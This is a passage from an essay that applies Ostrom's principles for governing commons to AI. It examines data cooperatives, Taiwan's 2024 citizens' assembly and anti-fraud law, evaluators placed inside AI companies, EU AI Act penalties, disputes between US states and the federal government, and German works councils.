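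Inequality alone would not prove that cooperation will fail. *The Drama of the Commons* (2002) reports that researchers who study unequal groups agree only that the relationship between inequality and success is complicated. A rich landowner may maintain a canal for everyone because he needs it himself. The problem arises when the stronger side needs nothing that the weaker side can withhold.

People who do no paid work can still have political influence, however. Pensioners in democracies vote in large numbers, and governments are wary of cutting their pensions. This suggests that a vote can protect people whose labour nobody needs. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old, in states that still depend on those workers. Their example shows that individuals can keep their influence after they stop being economically useful, but not whether a whole population could.

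Ostrom's cases also suggest a way to prepare. Landless tenants in the Philippines earned a lasting right to farm by building canals, labour that was valuable for a time. People whose work is still in demand could similarly bargain for ownership, legal rights or seats on governing bodies. Such claims are worth less if the courts that enforce them stop answering to the public, so it matters that accountable institutions are in place first, as it probably did in Norway.

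### Cheaper watching and talking

AI may also help people organize. It could check thousands of contracts for signs of broken rules, summarize a debate among a million citizens, or translate between groups that share no language. Kulveit and colleagues propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests, and Sahoo proposes that AI systems process information for public forums while people deliberate.

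Under Olson's inequality, a contribution that costs 10 and returns only 0.10 to the contributor in a group of 10,000 becomes worthwhile if AI cuts its cost to 0.05. Cheaper monitoring could therefore lead some latent groups to act. In a single group of a billion people, the return would be a millionth of one unit, so the cost would have to fall almost to zero, and the small groups at the bottom of a nested system would still be necessary.

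The reply answers the objection about size much better than the one about dispensability. A population that monitors its government perfectly may still be unable to make it act, just as the tuna commission's research did little good while nobody could make governments act on it. Citizens whose AI delegates run on a developer's computers could also discover how much they rely on tools that someone else controls, as Reddit's moderators did. Mowshowitz doubted that human oversight would mean much once the overseers knew they could not follow what the systems were doing.

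Easy monitoring and deliberation are therefore most useful while people still have something to withhold. They would help a union or parliament win lasting rights sooner, but they could not replace the bargaining power this requires.

### Centuries, decades and months

Most of the institutions Ostrom studied took a long time to form. The website Power Explained dates the first records of communal agreements at Törbel to 1224, 259 years before the village adopted its articles of 1483. The nine Philippine societies took about half a century to gather around one dam. In the groundwater basins under Los Angeles, where users had help from courts and engineers, getting from lawsuit to final judgment took 16 years in the West Basin and three in the Central Basin.

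AI has been moving much faster. METR, which tests AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute, using a stricter success rate, put the doubling time at about four months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). Even at that slower pace, the length would double nine times in three years, from one hour to 512, or about three months of full-time work. The trend may not last that long, and METR considers its measurements unreliable beyond 16 hours.

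Loss of influence depends on how fast organizations adopt AI systems, and they adopt them more slowly than the systems improve. In Sahoo's simulation, people's capacity to govern falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with the usual safeguards. These figures are not a forecast. Mowshowitz thinks the point of no return could come in well under ten years.

If Sahoo's range is roughly right, there would be time for a settlement like the West Basin's but not for customs to develop as they did at Törbel. Anyone trying to protect human influence in that time would have to work mainly through existing bodies such as unions, courts and parliaments, much as the Central Basin's producers did.

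## Proposals and rules that would apply the principles to AI

Some researchers and officials have proposed new institutions for AI, modelled on the commons, in addition to using existing bodies. Governments and developers have also introduced rules that resemble some of Ostrom's principles but don't draw on her work. In both cases, it matters a good deal whether the people affected have any share of the authority.

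### Trusts, cooperatives and shared computers

In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Eduardo Garrido-Merchán sorts institutions by the resource their members share. This may be data, computing power, models, energy, or knowledge such as the tests that researchers use to compare models. He rates them against the eight principles and describes ten recurring kinds, including these five:

| Institution | What members do | Example | Main weakness |
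|---|---|---|---|
| Data trust | Hand control of their data to a trustee who must by law act in their interest | Delacroix and Lawrence's 2019 proposal | Members may be able to leave but not to instruct the trustee |
| Data cooperative | Pool their data, vote on its use and share the proceeds | Hardjono and Pentland's 2019 model, based on credit unions | It has no computers of its own |
| Federated consortium | Train one model together, each on its own records | Hospitals that may not share patient files | It can punish a member only by expelling it |
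| Public computing pool | Apply for time on publicly owned supercomputers | America's National AI Research Resource; Europe's EuroHPC | Officials decide who gets time, not users |
| Open-weight collaboration | Build a model and publish its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour | BLOOM, a multilingual model from 2022 | It depends on borrowed computers |

Garrido-Merchán considers graduated sanctions the least developed of the eight principles. A hospital that sends its consortium corrupted data once faces the same penalty as one that does so every week, and there are no intermediate penalties like Castellón's small fines. He rated the principles by his own judgement and did not measure them.

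His main claim is that an institution sharing only one resource is fragile, and that combining several makes it more durable. For example, a data cooperative without its own computers has to rent them from a company, which can then set terms for using the cooperative's data. The reasoning is plausible, but he does not compare how long the institutions lasted. The workshop that built BLOOM, one of his best examples, ran for about a year, while the youngest of Ostrom's successes was more than 100 years old.

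When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, but the developer still decides how to build the next version, so the model is not a commons. Some commons restrict access. Under Indigenous data sovereignty, for example, a people collectively decides who may use data about them, which is closer to Ostrom's first principle than open access is.

Luis Lozano Paredes applied the principles to three working communities and summarized the results in *Governing the Ungovernable* (The Reflexive Machine, 2025). Prime Intellect trains models on processors that people around the world contribute, and its participants vote in proportion to the tokens they hold. EleutherAI, a volunteer group that reproduced leading language models, has no formal membership or constitution. Hugging Face, a company that hosts hundreds of thousands of models, combines its own policies with moderation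 by users.

Lozano Paredes concluded that such arrangements could complement state regulation or replace some of it. But token voting gives the largest owners the most say, as landholding did at Alicante. Garrido-Merchán warns that wealthy holders can capture such systems. EleutherAI has no clear membership boundary. Hugging Face's users, like Reddit's, depend on a company that owns the platform.

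### Systems that a community can switch off

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister until May 2024, and Caroline Green of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI start from communities rather than resources. Their six principles are attentiveness, responsibility, competence, responsiveness, solidarity and symbiosis, which they base on the political theorist Joan Tronto's work on care. Their proposal connects with Ostrom's work through its structure, which the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI* page calls a "polycentric ecosystem". Each community would have its own limited AI system, which Tang calls a *kami*, after the Japanese spirits of particular rivers or groves.

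In the podcast *6-Pack of Care*, Tang and Green (2025) described how a community would govern an AI system. People meet in an assembly to agree on what the system should and should not do. The supplier publicly pledges to follow those terms, and developers use the record of the discussion in training. People harmed by the system write tests for that harm, which others can run on every new version. A community that is unhappy with its supplier moves its data to another, and one that no longer needs its system switches it off.

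The tests would let the people affected act as monitors, and the threat to leave would act as a sanction. That threat is weak if people cannot take their data with them, so Tang wants governments to require suppliers to let them. Utah has passed such a law for social networks.

Green has tried the early steps in British social care. For about two years, people who receive care, carers, care companies and policymakers worked out together what responsible use of AI would mean, mostly without using AI. Technology suppliers who took part wrote a pledge, which other suppliers have been signing. Green's institute also built Dedicate, an assistant for family carers that uses material from support organizations. When Tang asked it a question unrelated to care, about what equipment to bring to a podcast, it replied that it did not know.

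These are sensible small projects, but they do not build the layers above them. Tang wants a "federation of kamis" with open standards, but has not explained who would settle a dispute between a clinic's system and a city's, or who would pay for the computers.

In a speech at Oxford, Tang warned that if AI makes every decision, people will lose the capacity for democracy through disuse. In the same speech, Tang praised a trial on a platform called Habermolt, where people teach AI agents their views and the agents deliberate with one another. Of the hundreds of agents that took part, 85 per cent favoured democratic processes over fixed values for guiding AI. But the agents did the deliberating, so the people they represented got little of the practice that Tang wants to preserve.

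### Taiwan's assembly of 447

Tang's main evidence that large populations can govern AI comes from Taiwan. In 2024, scammers were flooding social media with advertisements that used deepfakes (AI-made imitations) of trusted public figures to recommend investments. In Tang's account, the government invited randomly selected citizens to deliberate, their recommendations became law, and advertisements impersonating people fell by 94 per cent within a year.

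The government held the assembly online on 23 March 2024, working with Stanford and a Taiwanese university. According to Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, the government sent 200,000 text messages at random and received 1,760 valid replies, under 1%. The organizers chose participants from the respondents to match the population by sex, age and region, and separately recruited about 50 people from the digital industry.

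In the end 447 people attended, in 44 groups of about ten. They resembled the country in some ways but not in education, as about 88 per cent had been to college. Of those attending, 93 per cent needed a computer or the internet for work, though the organizers had hoped to match the national figure of 54 per cent.

Participants received a handbook with arguments for and against each proposal, and watched two short videos. The software gave each person a turn to speak, encouraged quiet members and transcribed the discussion. Each group chose two questions for a panel of eight experts. Participants filled in the same survey before and after the event.

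*Taiwan Deliberation on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, lists the assembly's four topics: whether to strengthen platforms' self-regulation or government supervision, and how platforms should use AI to analyse threats to reliable information, help users, and raise standards. The assembly was not convened to write an anti-fraud law, and scam advertisements were not one of its topics, though questions about fraud could easily have come up because the handbook covered deepfakes.

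Tang also said that 85 per cent of participants endorsed a core package and that the rest could live with it. The ministry's report gives separate ratings for each proposal instead of a vote on a package:

| Proposal | Support afterwards | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms should detect AI-generated content | About 89 per cent | +2.6 |
| Government should take primary responsibility | 86.2 per cent | −1.0 |
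| Government should impose large fines | 85.5 per cent | −4.4 |
| Platforms should take primary responsibility | 85.3 per cent | −3.2 |
| An independent citizens' group should oversee fact-checking | 79.4 per cent | −4.3 |
| Platforms should disclose their algorithms | 55.6 per cent | −27.5 |

Large majorities wanted both the platforms and the government to take primary responsibility, so the assembly did not settle its first question. Support for most proposals started high and fell slightly. The sharp drop in support on algorithms suggests participants reconsidered at least one idea after hearing the arguments against it.

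### How much of this became law

On 9 May 2024, about seven weeks after the assembly, the cabinet approved a draft Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act. Parliament passed it in July, and it came into force on 31 July, as Baker McKenzie's *Taiwan* reports. Tang said in one talk that the advertisements were regulated "only two months after" the assembly, which fits the date of the draft, not the law. Another of Tang's accounts gives the correct months.

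The ministry said at the time that citizens' views would provide "important references" for AI policy, and linked those views to the draft. But the government had adopted an anti-fraud strategy in July 2022 and, according to Taiwan's Ministry of Justice, had amended five laws by the time the cabinet approved the new bill. The assembly probably did not start the process, but it may have strengthened the case for strict rules, since most participants supported large fines.

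The act applies to Google, LINE, Meta and TikTok, according to Winkler Partners' *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*. They must verify who pays for advertisements, remove fraudulent ones by a deadline and publish transparency reports. Officials were slow to punish breaches. According to Taiwan News, the police complained in early 2025 that Meta removed scams only after they reported them and that the ministry had not fined it.

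The first fine, in May 2025, was NT$1 million. The second, in June, was NT$15 million (Taipei Times, 2025). In August the ministry fined Meta another NT$2.5 million for missing a 24-hour deadline, after complaints from Taipei's city government (TVBS News, *Meta fined NT$2.5 million for ad removal delay*, 2025). Rising penalties fit Ostrom's fifth principle, but the first two fines together came to about US$533,000, less than two minutes of Meta's worldwide revenue in 2024. Unlike Castellón's irrigators, a multinational company also has no neighbours to lose face with.

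### Checking the 94 per cent

Official figures show a fall at least as large as Tang claims. According to Taipei Times (2025), Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs counted more than 30,000 fake celebrity advertisements a week in May 2024 and fewer than 1,000 by June 2025. The ministry's *United Against Fraud* (July 2026) reports a fall from a 2024 peak of 38,139 a week to about 670 in June 2026.

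Other counts fell much less, or rose. Taipei Times (2024, 2025) reported police counts of the scam advertisements of all kinds that platforms removed. 陳 (2025), a reporter for the financial news site cnyes, gave the financial regulator's count of suspected scam advertisements on Meta and Google.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake celebrity ads a week | More than 30,000 (May 2024) | Fewer than 1,000 (June 2025) | Down more than 96 per cent |
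| Impersonation ads a week | 38,139 (2024 peak) | About 670 (June 2026) | Down 98 per cent |
| Scam ads that Meta removed | More than 46,500 (April–June 2024) | 26,074 (April–June 2025) | Down 44 per cent |
| Scam ads that Google removed | 1,466 (April–June 2024) | 418 (April–June 2025) | Down 71 per cent |
| Suspected scam ads logged by the financial regulator | About 21,800 (January–May 2024) | 23,330 (January–May 2025) | Up 7 per cent |

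The digital ministry's series covers only impersonation and starts from a very bad month or week. The broader counts depend on how hard officials look for scams and how readily people report them, so a rise can mean better detection. Together, the figures suggest that one conspicuous type of scam nearly disappeared from view, while advertising fraud as a whole fell much less.

Scammers may also have changed their methods. King of Computer Media's *Meta announced its anti-fraud results in Taiwan* (August 2026) reported that scams using single-page online shops had risen by 733 per cent. Meta said it had removed more than 3.1 million scam advertisements in Taiwan between January and mid-July, or roughly 110,000 a week. That total includes all types of scam, so it cannot be compared directly with the ministry's figure of 670, but it shows that scammers were still placing advertisements.

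Fewer people seem to have lost money, at least for a time. TVBS News' *Taiwan sees 48% drop in investment fraud cases* (2025) quotes the government's anti-fraud centre as saying that investment fraud cases fell from 186 to 90 a day between December 2024 and March 2025. A few months is too short to establish a trend.

The fall in fraudulent advertisements is better established than its cause. Tang credited the citizens, saying that the advertisements had declined "not because we built a smarter filter", but the ministry told reporters in June 2025 that AI had proved effective against them. The new law, the detection software and the platforms' own efforts all arrived within about a year, and no comparison separates their effects. Most of the fall also came before the larger fine. The assembly is good evidence that a few hundred strangers can usefully discuss a technical policy in an afternoon,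 but weak evidence that their discussion reduced fraud.

### Who appoints and pays the monitors

Ostrom's fourth principle requires monitors to be the resource's users or to answer to them. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, and Anthropic committed to doing so. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026).

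Evaluators inside a company could see much more than outsiders who test a finished model. But this access depends on the companies' own promises, and a company that invites evaluators in can ask them to leave. An evaluator that needs a developer's fees also has less freedom to criticize it. METR has not taken payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has relied on them for access to models.

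Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, and that President Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Companies normally choose and pay their external auditors.

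Törbel's official earned more by finding offenders, but an auditor who reports a serious breach may lose next year's contract. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, the US Congress partly addressed this conflict by creating a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The companies fund the board through a levy but do not choose its members.

State laws add some legal force. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but it lets developers choose the evaluators. A bill introduced in Illinois in 2025 goes further. It would require a yearly outside audit of whether developers had followed their own safety rules, though each developer would still write the rules and hire the auditor.

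California's act lets anyone report a serious safety incident to the state's emergency office and protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. But people outside the companies cannot appoint an inspector or see what the inspector sees.

### Europe's penalties

The European Union has the strongest sanctions. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind that chatbots run on. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and discuss remedies with the developer. If that fails, it can order changes or take the model off the market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. When setting a fine, the Commission has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

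This resembles Ostrom's graduated sanctions, and the largest penalties would be heavy. Three per cent of a year's turnover is about eleven days' sales, whereas Taiwan's fine on Meta equalled two minutes' sales. The monitors are publicly paid officials, so they don't depend on developers for contracts.

But the people affected have little direct part in it. This chapter of the act gives companies that build products on a model the right to complain to the Commission about the model's developer. It gives no such right to workers whom those products replace. The chapter's duties concern matters such as documentation, copyright and severe risks, and do not limit how much work or authority an organization hands over to AI. The act's requirements for human oversight of high-risk uses come closer to addressing this, but the EU has postponed its high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028,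 according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026).

### Washington and the states

The right to organize, Ostrom's seventh principle, is in dispute in the United States, where states have had to defend their power to regulate AI. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. That December, Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws his administration considered burdensome. The order also called for a federal law that would override many state rules, with exceptions for matters such as child safety.

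A president's order cannot cancel a state law without action by Congress or a court. New York's RAISE Act, which also covers the largest developers, was still due to take effect in January 2027. But the threat of a lawsuit can discourage states that have not yet legislated, and small states may not be able to afford a long one.

Supporters of a single national rule can reasonably argue that a developer cannot easily train a different model for each state, and Ostrom herself listed inconsistent policies among the problems of polycentric systems. A strong national law could also cover states that have none. But uniform rules could replace local ones that work, a danger Ostrom saw in Canada's fisheries. A federal minimum that states could exceed would avoid this but leave some inconsistency.

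### Delegates from below or inspectors from above

Nested enterprises build authority upward from small groups, but most of these arrangements are run from the top. The Commission appoints experts, companies admit evaluators, and a ministry invites citizens, and each of these bodies decides what to do with the advice it receives.

In Taiwan, the organizers combined individual survey answers, and the 44 groups had no continuing role. Each group could instead have elected a delegate to a single upper group of manageable size. Unlike delegates in a federation, the 447 participants were a random sample, and they represented 23 million people because they were supposed to resemble them. Those people had not chosen the participants and could not replace them. A random sample can work well for a single judgement, but it does not give people an organization that can watch a platform for years or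 withhold something the platform needs.

Federated hospital consortia come closer to Ostrom's nested groups, because each hospital keeps its own records and can refuse to take part. EuroHPC also has layers, but its members are mostly countries, and researchers apply to it for computer time. American states have their own authority, but each already has hundreds of thousands or millions of people.

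Germany has an older system that builds up from small groups. Under its Works Constitution Act, employees in a workplace with at least five permanent staff can elect a works council. Where a company has several councils, each sends delegates to a central one. Since 2021, a council that has to assess an AI system can bring in an expert at the employer's expense, so the people affected choose the monitor. Employers also need a council's agreement, or an arbitration ruling, to introduce technology that monitors staff.

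Works councils generally cannot stop an employer from replacing workers, though they can negotiate compensation. Many German workplaces have never elected one, and a council exists only as long as there are employees to elect it.
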